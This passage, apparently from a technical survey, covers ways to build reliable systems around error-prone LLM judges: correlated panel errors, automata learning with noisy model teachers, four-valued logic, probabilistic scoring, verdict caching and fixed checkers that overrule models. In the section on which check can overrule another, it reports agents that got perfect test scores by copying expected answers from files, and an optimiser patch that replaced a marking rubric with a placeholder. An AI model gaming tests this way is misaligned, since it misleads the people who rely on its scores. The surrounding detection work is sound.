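The contract company should first measure which errors its candidate judges share. It can run them all on the same labelled clauses and count how often each pair is wrong together, counting false accepts and false rejects separately. If two judges each miss ten of 100 uncapped clauses, they will share about one miss if their errors are independent and four or five if rho is 0.4. If each misses only two, 100 clauses are too few to distinguish these cases. The company should also compare the panel with its best single judge on clauses it did not use to choose either.

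The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more accurate and made more varied errors. They replaced models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The accuracy gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and may be smaller on new items, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

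A panel can also be used without a majority vote. Since a false accept costs the company more than a false reject, the company could send a clause to the lawyer if any of three judges answers "yes". Suppose each judge misses 10% of uncapped clauses and wrongly flags 5% of capped ones. If their errors were independent, all three would miss an uncapped clause only 0.1% of the time. With a rho of 0.4, the beta-binomial model gives 2.8%, which is 28 times as high but still much lower than one judge's 10%. At the same rho, the lawyer would get about 3.6 needless flags in a contract with 37 capped clauses, compared with 1.9 from a single judge.

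Unanimous verdicts still need some checking. On Kohli's main test, the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on. For fact-checking, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's members are likely to accept the same false claim, and checks those acceptances against evidence.

The contract checker could use a plain text search for phrases such as "except" and "other than" near a liability cap as a second source of evidence. A fourth language model would interpret clause 17 much as the first three did, but the search would find the word "except" even if all three had missed its meaning. The search could not overturn three verdicts of "no" if it counted as just one more vote, so the company should send the clause to the lawyer whenever the search finds a match, regardless of the vote.

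## Learning algorithms and logics that allow for wrong verdicts

Even with voting and panels, the judge gets some questions wrong every time. Researchers have therefore also changed the symbolic part of the loop to allow for wrong verdicts. Some systems learn a rule from many noisy answers, and others use a logic that limits the effect of a false or contradictory fact.

### Learning a rule from examples

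Suppose the contract company wants to check its agent's logs against a policy that the agent must never send a contract while an edit is waiting for a lawyer's review. A small automaton can do this by reading the log one event at a time and tracking only whether there is an unreviewed edit and whether the agent has already broken the policy. An engineer could write this automaton by hand. For a vaguer policy, the company might prefer a program that learns the automaton by showing sample logs to a language model and asking whether each one complies.

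The standard method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It sends a teacher membership queries about single strings, as described earlier, and *equivalence queries*, which ask whether a complete automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) implements the method in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, but no such proof can guarantee that the teacher's answers are correct.

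L* gives two strings the same state unless adding some continuation to both makes one acceptable and the other not. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) traces this rule to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the company's policy, "edit" and "edit, review" lead to different states because the agent may send the contract after "edit, review" but not after "edit" alone.

The program can't try every continuation, so it fills in a table with a few of them. Chen and colleagues use the example of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's:

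| Start of the string | Nothing added | "a" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| b | yes | no |
| aa | yes | no |
| ab | no | yes |

The table has only two different rows, so L* builds two states, one for an even number of a's and one for an odd number. The row for "b" matches the row for the empty string, which means reading a "b" at the start doesn't change the state.

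Suppose the teacher is a language model and wrongly answers "yes" for the string "ba". The row for "b" becomes "yes, yes", which matches neither of the others, so L* adds a third state that shouldn't exist. Asking more membership queries doesn't remove it. Every automaton L* builds agrees with its table, so all later ones accept "ba" and a correct teacher will reject them. The smallest automaton that accepts "ba" and is otherwise correct has five states instead of two.

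Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, describe this conflict between wrong answers and later counterexamples. LearnAnyway, an algorithm from 1997, resolves it by correcting the stored answer whenever a counterexample exposes a mistake. This works if the number of errors is finite and the counterexamples are short. To analyse a long counterexample, the learner has to query many new strings, and the model could get any of them wrong.

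### Comparing many answers at once

Chen and colleagues' newer algorithm, CAPAL, uses many answers to decide whether two strings lead to the same state. It stores the first answer to each question and reuses it, since asking again would only repeat a persistent error. From a few dozen answers, it makes a deliberately high estimate of e, the share of answers that are wrong. It then appends each of many suffixes to both strings and counts how often the two stored answers disagree.

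If two strings share a state, the correct answers agree after every suffix. The stored answers then disagree only when exactly one of the two is wrong. The probability of this is the *noise floor*:

noise floor = 2e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 10%, the noise floor is 18%. If a suffix separates the strings, their stored answers disagree 82% of the time, because they agree only when exactly one is wrong. If half of the suffixes separate the strings, the answers should therefore disagree on about 50% of all suffixes, which is easy to distinguish from 18%. If only one suffix in ten separates them, the expected disagreement is 24%. The number of suffixes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the expected disagreement and the noise floor, so the second case needs about 25 times as many.

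CAPAL allows for luck by adding a tolerance to the noise floor:

tolerance = √(ln(2/α) / (2m))

Here m is the number of suffixes and α is the accepted risk of splitting one real state into two. With 200 suffixes and a risk of 5%, the tolerance is about 10 percentage points, so the program declares two strings different if they disagree on more than 28% of suffixes. With few suffixes, the formula gives a tolerance too wide to be useful, so CAPAL caps it.

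Chen and colleagues follow one run on the language of strings with an even number of a's. The error rate is 10%, and the threshold for declaring two strings different is 30%. The program first compares the empty string with "a", using eight suffixes. Every suffix in fact separates them, but the program stops counting at the third disagreement, because three of eight (37.5%) is above the threshold, and gives "a" its own state. On the next pass, "b" and the empty string disagree on 25% of suffixes, so the program treats this as noise and keeps them in the same state. Eight suffixes are enough for an illustration but too few for reliable use, since the disagreement rate between two strings that share a state would exceed the threshold about 16% of the time.

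The automaton has the right two states and the right transitions between them. However, the judge had wrongly accepted the string "a", so both states accept and the automaton accepts every string. The equivalence oracle returns "a" as a counterexample. CAPAL overwrites the stored answer and makes the state that "a" leads to rejecting. Normally a majority of stored answers decides whether a state accepts, but a counterexample overrides it. The corrected automaton passes the next equivalence query, and the run ends. When a counterexample reveals a wrong transition instead of a wrong label, CAPAL adds to the table the suffix that exposed the error.

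Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the exact target with high probability if the error rate is below one half and the equivalence oracle is perfect. The proof that the final automaton is correct takes one line, because CAPAL stops only when the perfect oracle approves it. The judge's accuracy affects how much work CAPAL must do to find that automaton.

The proof also treats errors as random flips, but a model that misapplies a rule makes systematic errors. Suppose the judge treats one review by a lawyer as covering all later edits. It will give the same answers for "edit, review" and "edit, review, edit", whatever follows. The disagreement is zero, so the program merges two states that should be separate. A counterexample corrects the answer for only one string. With eight suffixes and a threshold of 30%, the program would need at least three such corrections to separate the states.

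### How many automata the programs learned

In the main experiments, GPT-4o answered the membership queries at a temperature of 0.9, using a short English description of each language. The researchers compared CAPAL with L*, LearnAnyway and TTT, a more efficient relative of L* that arranges its suffixes in a tree. They also tried several prompts: one had the model reason before answering, another added a second call to check the reasoning, and a third added similar strings with known answers. The table gives the share of automata that each program learned exactly.

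| Prompt | Wrong answers | L* | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Reasoning and second check | 4.4% | 43% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
| Reasoning and similar strings | 4.7% | 54% | 57% | 71% | 82% |

With correct answers, all four programs learned every automaton. An error rate under 5% made L* fail on about half of them. Better prompts helped more than better algorithms. CAPAL with the plainest prompt did worse than L* with reasoning.

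The difference between CAPAL and LearnAnyway is less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues describe a collection of 200 automata, but every score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/28, and their 2024 paper used 28 textbook exercises. If the comparison covers 28 automata, CAPAL leads by three automata with the best prompt and trails by one with the second-check prompt. CAPAL's clearer advantage is that it makes fewer model calls, about 30 per automaton with the reasoning prompts, compared with about 52 for LearnAnyway. A fifth set-up, in which the model wrote a checking program once and that program answered every query, did better than all of these.

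Under the theorem, CAPAL should succeed with high probability. Its failures most likely occurred because GPT-4o's errors clustered on particular kinds of string instead of being spread at random. In a separate test with simulated random errors, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway as the noise increased. Above an error rate of about 18%, a program that learned only from a fixed set of labelled examples, without membership queries, could be more efficient than CAPAL.

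### Where trustworthy counterexamples come from

Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with a faulty equivalence oracle, which failed to return a counterexample to a wrong automaton with a probability of up to 10%. CAPAL still learned the right automaton in roughly 80% to 95% of runs. The oracle can mistakenly approve any wrong automaton that CAPAL proposes along the way. If a run goes through two wrong automata and the oracle misses 10% of errors, the run ends too early 19% of the time. They then called the oracle up to four times and accepted an automaton only if all four calls found no counterexample. This cuts the chance of missing an error from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, and accuracy returned to nearly 100%.

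That remedy, like voting, depends on each call being an independent attempt. If the oracle is a test suite with no log in which an edit follows a review, running it four times won't help. The experiment also covered only missed counterexamples, not false ones. A false counterexample would do more harm, because CAPAL treats counterexamples as certain and lets them override everything else it has stored.

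Few teachers can answer an equivalence query. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) leaves such queries out because non-experts can't be expected to tell whether a formal specification captures exactly what they meant. Instead, it asks users to classify individual examples and give hints in ordinary language. Another substitute is to test the automaton on random examples. As with the earlier spot checks of unanimous verdicts, if the automaton agreed with a lawyer on all of about 300 random logs, its error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The model can't replace the lawyer here, because its persistent errors would then be returned as counterexamples.

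*CEDAR* gets its counterexamples by executing the automata it learns. It uses CAPAL to learn automata for tasks in the video game Minecraft, with GPT-5.5 answering the membership queries. To test an automaton for mining diamonds, the program follows the shortest path to an accepting state and carries out the actions along it. If the automaton accepts but the agent has no diamond, the recorded sequence of events becomes a counterexample. In a second simulator, an agent failed to cook a potato because its camera was pointing the wrong way. The failed run produced a counterexample, and adding an action for looking up fixed the problem without another model call.

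CEDAR also learns automata for restrictions, such as sleeping at night, and combines them with the automata for tasks. The combined automaton accepts exactly the sequences that both parts accept. The paper compares CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents that write code, on the instruction to collect diamonds but sleep at night. CEDAR found a diamond and respected the restriction in all five runs. Neither Voyager nor CodeAct did both in any run, even with an added check that it was not night. That check ran only when a piece of code finished, so a long-running skill could continue after dark.

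Each set-up had only five runs, so the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are wide, at 48% to 100% for CEDAR and 0% to 52% for each rival. The difference is still unlikely to be luck. If CEDAR and one rival were equally good and had five successes between them, the chance that all five were CEDAR's would be 1 in 252. It is unknown whether the advantage extends beyond a few Minecraft tasks.

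Execution can show that the agent has no diamond but not that the user wanted it to sleep, so CEDAR also accepts counterexamples from people for restrictions. One author supplied eight for sleeping at night, five for mining only at night and four for staying in a particular forest. The paper says that the comparisons with the code-writing agents used no human counterexamples, which seems inconsistent with the eight it lists for the same sleeping rule. It also warns that a person who shares the model's misunderstanding will lead the program towards the wrong automaton.

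The simulator also misses some errors. When the researchers deliberately damaged correct automata, execution exposed the fault 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. Four attempts would reduce the misses for emerald ore to about 7% if each explored a different part of the world, but would barely reduce them if all four took the same route.

The contract company would have more trouble finding counterexamples than a Minecraft agent. An email server delivers an unreviewed contract without raising an error, so executing the learned policy would not reveal its mistakes. A lawyer would have to find counterexamples by reading logs, and the automaton could only express policies about events that the logs record.

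### Letting the model say it is unsure

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) designed the earlier *L\*LM* to reduce the number of invented answers. They noticed that a model would often write in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answer "yes" or "no" anyway, so they restricted its final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner ignored every "unsure" and asked about another string.

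The experiments used a robot that moves around a grid. It has to avoid lava and reach a charging tile, and if it gets wet it must dry off before charging. In some runs, the researchers left the drying rule out of the description given to the model, and the missing information came from two demonstrations. In one, the robot slips into water and then detours across a drying tile. The detour would make little sense unless the direct route to the charger was forbidden, so the program infers that "water, charger" is probably a negative example.

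Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results, particularly for L*. L* needs an entry in every cell of its table, so the researchers had to record each "unsure" as a "no". The alternative learner finds two small automata that fit all the examples so far and queries the model on a string they classify differently. Each query rules out at least one of the two, whereas L* makes many queries that make little difference, and the model may hallucinate an answer to any of them. The alternative learner did as well as L* or better throughout.

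The evidence comes from one task and one model, Mixtral 8x7B, which is now very old. Even with the full description, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. An "unsure" option helps only if the model chooses it when it would otherwise answer wrongly. A judge that misreads the exception in clause 17 would give a wrong verdict instead of answering "unsure".

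### A logic with four values

Conflicting verdicts cause a different problem for the contract checker. In the earlier example, a rule implied that clause 31 was uncapped, but the judge answered "no". In classical logic, the program could then prove any statement from this contradiction.

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described how a computer could reason from sources that contradict one another. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* builds such a Belnap computer with a language model as the source. For every basic claim, the program asks the judge in one prompt whether it can verify the claim and in another whether it can refute it. The two answers give four possible values:

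| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | contradictory | true |
| **Cannot verify** | false | unknown |

A claim can also become contradictory when a rule derives it and the judge refutes it, as with clause 31. The earlier classical proof used "clause 31 is not uncapped" to eliminate the first part of "clause 31 is uncapped or the contract is safe". In Belnap's logic, a claim can be both true and false, so evidence that it is false doesn't eliminate it. The "or" statement remains true because its first part is still true, and nothing follows about whether the contract is safe.

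The researchers demonstrated this with a set of rules about medicines. They entered 28 rules and 200 facts, some of them deliberately wrong, such as a rule that drugs like Valium are not addictive. The program derived 712 further claims, had GPT-4o check each one, and found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule implied were non-addictive. A classical reasoner could have proved anything from any one of these contradictions, but here they did not affect the other conclusions. The planted errors concerned well-known facts about common drugs, so the example shows how the logic works but is little evidence of how many subtle mistakes a judge would catch.

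The "sound and complete" in the paper's title describes the relation between verdicts and conclusions. A proof system is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. The researchers prove that a particular system for this type of logic keeps both properties when a language model supplies the values of the basic claims. Their proof relies on the program storing the first value it gets for each claim and never changing it, so within one reasoning process the model behaves like any fixed assignment of values. Conversely, any assignment could have come from some model. Nothing in the argument depends on the values being right, so the theorem would also hold if the program chose each value by tossing a coin.

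A wrong but definite verdict therefore does the same damage as in classical logic. If the judge fails to verify the claim that clause 17 is uncapped and wrongly refutes it, the program records "false" and reasons correctly from that mistake. It detects a problem only if some rule leads to the opposite conclusion.

Asking both questions made the definite verdicts more reliable. On 400 claims from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, three leading models from 2024 and 2025 scored 0.657 out of 1 when asked only whether a claim was true, and 0.736 when asked to verify and refute it. The second score covers only the 58% of claims that came out as true or false. It excludes the contradictory claims (about 31%) and the unknown ones (11%). These were probably harder than average, so excluding them probably accounts for part of the improvement. At the same rates, the contract checker would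 send about 17 of the 40 clauses in each contract to a lawyer.

Models from different developers also show uncertainty in different ways. In one test, GPT models both verified and refuted the same claim in 59% of cases, and almost always did at least one. Claude models did both for 20% of claims and neither for 30%. A program that treats "contradictory" and "unknown" differently would behave differently after a change of model, even if both models were equally accurate.

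### Calculating with probabilities

*OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) records the judge's uncertainty as a probability. It handles searches such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A model first translates the search into a logical formula. For each candidate, OrLog then prompts the model to judge whether each basic fact holds, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False", as in the earlier formula for p(yes). It passes these scores to ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities.

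Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 for being a museum, 0.8 for being in Paris, 0.1 for being in Amsterdam and 0.2 for being an art museum. ProbLog treats these facts as independent unless the program says otherwise. The chance that the candidate is in at least one of the two cities is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82, and the chance that it is a museum in at least one of them but not an art museum is 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.8, or about 59%.

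Hoveyda and colleagues tested this on 1,727 searches, each time reordering 20 candidates from an ordinary search engine. When the model had a Wikipedia description of each candidate, OrLog put a correct one first in 30.8% of searches, compared with 26.3% when the same model judged the whole search in one step. No method could have exceeded 57%, because the other searches had no correct candidate among the 20. OrLog also generated about six tokens per candidate instead of 47.

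OrLog's advantage over the model alone was largest in searches containing "or", which the model alone tended to read as "and", and negligible in searches that used only "and". OrLog also had scores, while the model alone returned only true or false and so couldn't rank two candidates that both passed. But scores should have helped equally in both kinds of search, so they probably don't explain much of the advantage.

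Without the descriptions, OrLog found a correct first result in only 16.1% of searches, compared with 19.2% for the model on its own and 18.2% for the search engine's original order. Hoveyda and colleagues attribute this to miscalibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the facts that score 0.7 are true. The logic compounds small miscalibrations by combining many scores. If the contract checker's judge gives each of 40 clauses a 2% chance of being uncapped, ProbLog calculates a 45% chance that the contract has no uncapped clause. If the true figure is 0.5% per clause, the right answer is 82%.

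Dependence between facts causes errors even when every score is calibrated. Suppose clauses 17 and 31 each have a 30% chance of being uncapped. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is uncapped is 51%. If clause 31 adopts the terms of clause 17, so that it is uncapped exactly when clause 17 is, the chance is 30%. A programmer can remove this error by giving ProbLog one score for clause 17 and a rule that derives clause 31 from it. It is much harder to write a rule for dependence that comes from the judge, such as a tendency to overlook exceptions in every clause of a certain form.

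### Letting a person overrule the model

In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), the model only proposes contradictions, and a human expert decides whether they are real. The expert states what they accept and deny about a subject, and the model looks for statements that conflict. The expert then either resolves the conflict by withdrawing or refining a statement, or rejects the model's objection. Only conflicts that the expert accepts enter the knowledge base. In the contract company, the model might propose that "liability is capped throughout" conflicts with the exception in clause 17, and a lawyer would decide whether it does.

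Missing a real conflict is much worse here than reporting a false one, because the expert can reject a false report in about a minute but isn't shown a conflict the model missed. The design limits how far a mistaken acceptance can spread, because the knowledge base doesn't chain accepted inferences automatically. If the expert has agreed that A leads to B and that B leads to C, the program does not conclude that A leads to C.

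Allen tried Elenchus on a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard for recording where data came from. The expert was an editor of the standard's specifications. Six of the model's seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had documented in retrospect. The expert withdrew one statement after remembering that another document extended it. This was a single session with someone who already knew the debates, and the model may have been trained on those public documents. The session shows that the method can organize an expert's knowledge, but not that it finds conflicts the expert would have missed.

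### What each design needs from outside the model

All six designs use the model's verdicts without trusting them fully, but the information that makes up for wrong verdicts comes from different places.

| Design | What the model supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CAPAL | Yes-or-no answers about strings | Correct counterexamples |
| CEDAR | Yes-or-no answers about strings | Test runs, and a person for rules that test runs can't check |
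| L*LM | Yes, no or unsure | Demonstrations of the task |
| Belnap computer | Attempts to verify and to refute | Rules or facts that can conflict with a wrong verdict, and someone to settle the conflict |
| OrLog | A score for each fact | Source texts, and labelled cases to test calibration |
| Elenchus | Proposed contradictions | An expert who rules on each one |

If the judge wrongly rates clause 17 as almost certainly capped, none of these designs will correct the error without that outside information. The Belnap computer records "false", OrLog starts from a very low score, and the model in Elenchus raises no objection. CAPAL would accept a correction, but only after somebody finds the mistake.

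The company can still choose a design based on the evidence it already has. It could test the calibration of a judge's scores on the hundreds of old contracts that lawyers have reviewed. Its contracts contain many clauses that refer to one another, so the Belnap computer has many chances to find conflicts. The logs for the policy on unreviewed edits are unlabeled, so a lawyer would have to label some of them before a learning algorithm could make much use of the model's answers.

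## Fixed checkers and rules that outrank the model

The designs in the previous section repeatedly call the model for verdicts and try to limit the harm from its mistakes. A company can also make fewer decisions depend on new verdicts. It can reuse stored verdicts, have the model write a checking program once, let fixed rules overrule the model, or treat the model's work as provisional until it passes a check.

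### Storing verdicts

Suppose the contract checker saves every verdict and looks for a saved one before calling the model. A supplier who resubmits an unchanged clause 20 times then gets the same answer each time. The chance that an uncapped clause passes stays at 5%, as on the first call, instead of rising to the 64% calculated earlier. Rerunning the whole contract also gives the same 40 verdicts, even with a hosted model that doesn't offer bit-exact inference.

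The program also saves wrong verdicts and repeats them on every later run. Taking a vote across several calls before saving removes many of the errors that vary from call to call, but not the persistent ones. The company pays for the extra calls only once per clause.

The program finds a saved verdict by its *key*, which has to include everything that could change the answer. *Caching*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists the model's name and web address, the full prompt, settings such as temperature, the tools available to the model, and the repetition number. Without the repetition number, a vote of three would count the same saved answer three times. Code from the Go programming language project saves the result of a policy check under the checker's name and a hash of the policies, the text and the prompts (a short code computed from them).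 Editing a policy changes the hash, so the program no longer finds the old results.

The contract checker's key should also include any definitions a clause relies on. Clause 17 limits liability to one year's fees, and a supplier could redefine "fees" in clause 2 without changing clause 17. If the key contained only the text of clause 17, the program would reuse a verdict based on the old definition.

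A model's name doesn't fully identify the judge. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement. Twelve deployments changed their label on at least one request. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed some part of its output on 31 requests through Anthropic's own service but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label for one or two requests changed between days under the same model name. Suzuki's own repeatable system also changed its output when the GPU type or scheduling settings changed, so the record has to include both.

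*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a related problem with services that pass requests on to other providers. By default, such a service may send requests for the same model to whichever provider is available, and providers run the model at different numerical precisions. According to the paper, recording only the model's name therefore does not identify exactly which judge was used. The researchers fixed the provider, recorded which one answered, and repeated any request that another provider handled.

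The company should save the judge's whole response as well as its "yes" or "no" label. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 requests in one day but cited different passages on 23. If the program kept only the label and asked for the reasons later, the lawyer might read reasons unrelated to the saved label.

Some systems also reuse stored answers for questions that are only similar. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) uses a second judge to check that details such as names, times and quantities match. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 such pairs. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but a phrase as short as "except for breaches of confidentiality" reverses the verdict on clause 17. A second judge also reintroduces the noise that storing answers was meant to remove.

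The contract checker should therefore require an exact match. A supplier can still get a fresh verdict by moving a comma, so the program should also count the new versions of each clause. If it sends the clause to a lawyer after two rejections, an uncapped clause has about a 10% chance of being approved.

Changes to the prompt or the recorded model version retire old entries automatically, because the key no longer matches. Other entries have to go for different reasons:

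- A lawyer corrects a verdict. The program should overwrite the entry and mark it as final, much as Chen and colleagues' algorithm lets a counterexample override a stored answer.
- The model changes without a new name. The company could rescore labelled clauses at intervals, as Sunkavalli did with 12 fixed essays, and retire its saved verdicts if the results shift by more than the usual flip rate.
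- The entry expires. UK AISI's software discards answers after a week by default, which suits development. A company that may have to explain an approval years later should stop using old entries but keep them in an archive.

Nobody should delete an entry just because they dislike the verdict, since that would bring back resubmission by another route.

An engineer measuring the flip rate has to turn off caching. *Response Cache*, the documentation of another testing tool, describes a cache that never saves randomly sampled answers, so that each repeated call produces a new sample.

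### Having the model write the checker

A *fixed checker* is a deterministic program that gives verdicts in the model's place. A language model can write the checker, which then answers the question without further calls to the model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on learning automata, GPT-4o read the English description of a language and wrote a Python function that answered every membership query. For the language of strings that end in "ab", for example, the function only has to check the last two symbols.

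The functions were wrong on 1.3% of queries, compared with 15.6% for GPT-4o's direct answers, and they needed only one model call per automaton. With these functions as the judge, CAPAL learned 93% of the automata exactly and L* learned 68%.

L* succeeds when every answer is right, so in each of the 32% of cases where it failed, a function presumably gave at least one wrong answer. That is a high share of faulty functions given that the average error was 1.3%. A function based on a misreading of the description is wrong about every string the misreading affects, but a programmer can find the mistake by testing the function on labelled strings, then correct it permanently.

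*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to mathematics. It takes known theorems and removes one condition from each, which often makes the statement false. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement has a counterexample, 2. A checker for this statement would test whether a proposed number is prime and not odd. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checker for each statement, and 4,707 statements remained after filtering.

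One of the researchers then reviewed 177 decisions the checkers had made on models' proposed counterexamples. The checkers were right on 99 of the 101 they accepted and 74 of the 76 they rejected, or 97.7% overall. The median check took 132 milliseconds. The sample is small, though, and the true share of accepted counterexamples that are wrong could be as high as about 7%.

The researchers audited the checkers' decisions because the code was hard to judge directly. Many checkers take shortcuts that worked on the inputs that came up but would fail on some conceivable ones, so being able to read a program is less of a safeguard than it sounds. But a fixed program will keep giving the same answers on the audited cases, while a language model's answers may change after an audit.

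Both projects used questions that were *decidable*, meaning that a program can answer them for any input in a finite number of steps, or close enough to decidable for shortcuts to work. "Is liability uncapped?" depends on the meaning of English prose, so a program can only look for signs of the answer.

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that use such signs to grade how well a passage answers a search query. For a query about when the Salvation Army began, one program looked for the organisation's name and for sentences that combined a word for founding with the year 1865 or 1878. The final grade was the average of the grades from three such programs, rounded down.

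On three collections of searches, the programs matched the official human grades about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it judged the passages itself. On a collection about Covid-19, which had longer documents and more detailed questions, the programs' agreement with the human grades (alpha) was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet. The programs' alpha rose to 0.63 when the model that wrote them was given 16 graded documents per topic.

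Programs that search for set phrases can miss a relevant passage that uses different wording. For the query "what is cold bridging", one relevant passage explained that heat and cold travel across anything in a wall that isn't insulation, "as a bridge". All three programs gave it the lowest grade because they searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage never used, while Sonnet graded it correctly.

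A program that detects uncapped liability would have the same weakness. The search for "except" suggested earlier would catch clause 17, but it would miss a clause stating that "this limit applies only to claims for late delivery", which leaves all other claims uncapped without using a word like "except". Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of using labelled errors to correct their programs, and none improved the grades on new passages. So the company should not expect to complete its program by adding a phrase for each missed clause.

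### Deciding which check can overrule the other

When a fixed check and a judge examine the same thing, the program needs a rule for disagreements. Wahi adopted such a rule after the failures described earlier, such as when the optimiser won by replacing a marking rubric with a placeholder. In the later system, one model diagnoses why an agent failed, a second proposes a patch to the agent's instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, judges the patch.

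Before the Teacher sees a patch, ordinary code runs four checks. The first two limit the number of edits and of added examples. The third searches for wording that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and the fourth confirms that the patched instructions still load and keep the required output format. Let M(p) be 1 if patch p passes all four checks, and T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves it. The program applies the patch only if:

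M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

The symbol ∧ means "and". The program then reruns the tests and keeps the patch only if:

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

S stands for the current instructions, S ⊕ p for the patched ones, and R for the share of training cases that the agent passes. The Teacher can reject a patch that passed the mechanical checks, but it can't accept one that failed them.

The contract checker follows the same rule if its word search can flag a clause but never clear one. Suppose the judge misses 10% of uncapped clauses and the search misses 50%. If their errors are independent, only 5% get past both. But using both also produces more needless flags. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of capped clauses and the search wrongly flags 10%, a contract with 37 capped clauses gets about 5.4 needless flags on average, compared with 1.9 from the judge alone. A program that let either check clear a clause would produce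 fewer needless flags but miss more uncapped clauses.

People should not be able to override a failed check either. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a human reviewer may change a rule or authorise a different action, but approval doesn't turn a failed check into a passed one, and the new action must go through the checks again. If a lawyer at the contract company decides that an exception for fraud is acceptable, she should add it to the written policy, so that the next supplier gets the same treatment and the log records the reason.

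Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 optimisation rounds. Three patches told the agent to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, and one was the placeholder. The remaining cases show more about what the mechanical checks and the Teacher can miss.

Six patches passed every mechanical check and the Teacher approved them, but they made the agent worse. One cut its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The program reran the tests and reversed all six. The rerun was the most important check because the Teacher reads the text of a patch and can't observe how an agent will behave with it.

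However, the rerun isn't fully independent of the judge. In two of the ten test suites, which cover free-form contract work, a language model decides whether the agent passed. A patch that exploits that model's mistakes would also pass the final test. Slightly harmful patches can also survive, because the program keeps patches that leave the score unchanged, and rerunning an unchanged suite can move the score by one case.

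The last of the 13 cases involved cheating. Agents scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite by copying the expected answers from files they had found. Without access to the files, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%. A badly written test case revealed the cheating. It required agents to report a single full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do, yet the runs with perfect scores had reported it. Wahi now plants impossible cases in the suites and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

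The search for forbidden wording catches only phrases that somebody thought to list. The instructions for the proposing model allowed four edits and three examples, but the code allowed only two edits and one example, so the program could reject a patch that followed the instructions. Three of the 11 failure types in the paper cannot be corrected by mechanical rules such as edit limits or phrase searches. In one of these, which involves misplaced priorities, the judge failed an agent for not reporting a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly reported an illegal 36-month contract term.

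### Letting the work vary but not the record

Some variation is harmless. If the drafting tool writes a different but acceptable replacement for clause 17 on each run, the company has no reason to insist on identical wording. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) builds on this with a design it calls the Deterministic Envelope. The process starts from an accepted state, such as the current contract. The model can then work in any way, but its output is provisional until an exit check decides whether it becomes the new accepted state.

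Before the run, the company decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. The model can't change these conditions. Two results are equivalent if they match on every property that matters, even if they look different.

The paper's example is a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. One run passes all seven exit conditions. A second uses a library that the company hasn't approved, so the check rejects it even though the feature may work. A third passes with differently structured code, so it counts as equivalent to the first. However, no condition mentions lowercase IBANs, so the check can't prevent one accepted version from allowing them and another from refusing them.

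*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) applies a similar separation at each step of a program. The workflow state records only which checks have passed, while a second record keeps every draft and the feedback on it. When a draft fails a check, the workflow state stays the same, so the program can't move forward. The model then tries again with the feedback until it passes or reaches a retry limit. In tests on three coding tasks with 13 small models, this method raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points among models that could follow instructions reliably, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost.

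These results depend on checks that don't vary. If a noisy judge replaced them, every retry would give a bad draft another chance to pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that an exit check becomes probabilistic when a second model performs it, but they don't say when such a check would be good enough. Their design is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it makes processes more stable.

They suggest choosing the type of check by how easily the company can check a result and undo its effects:

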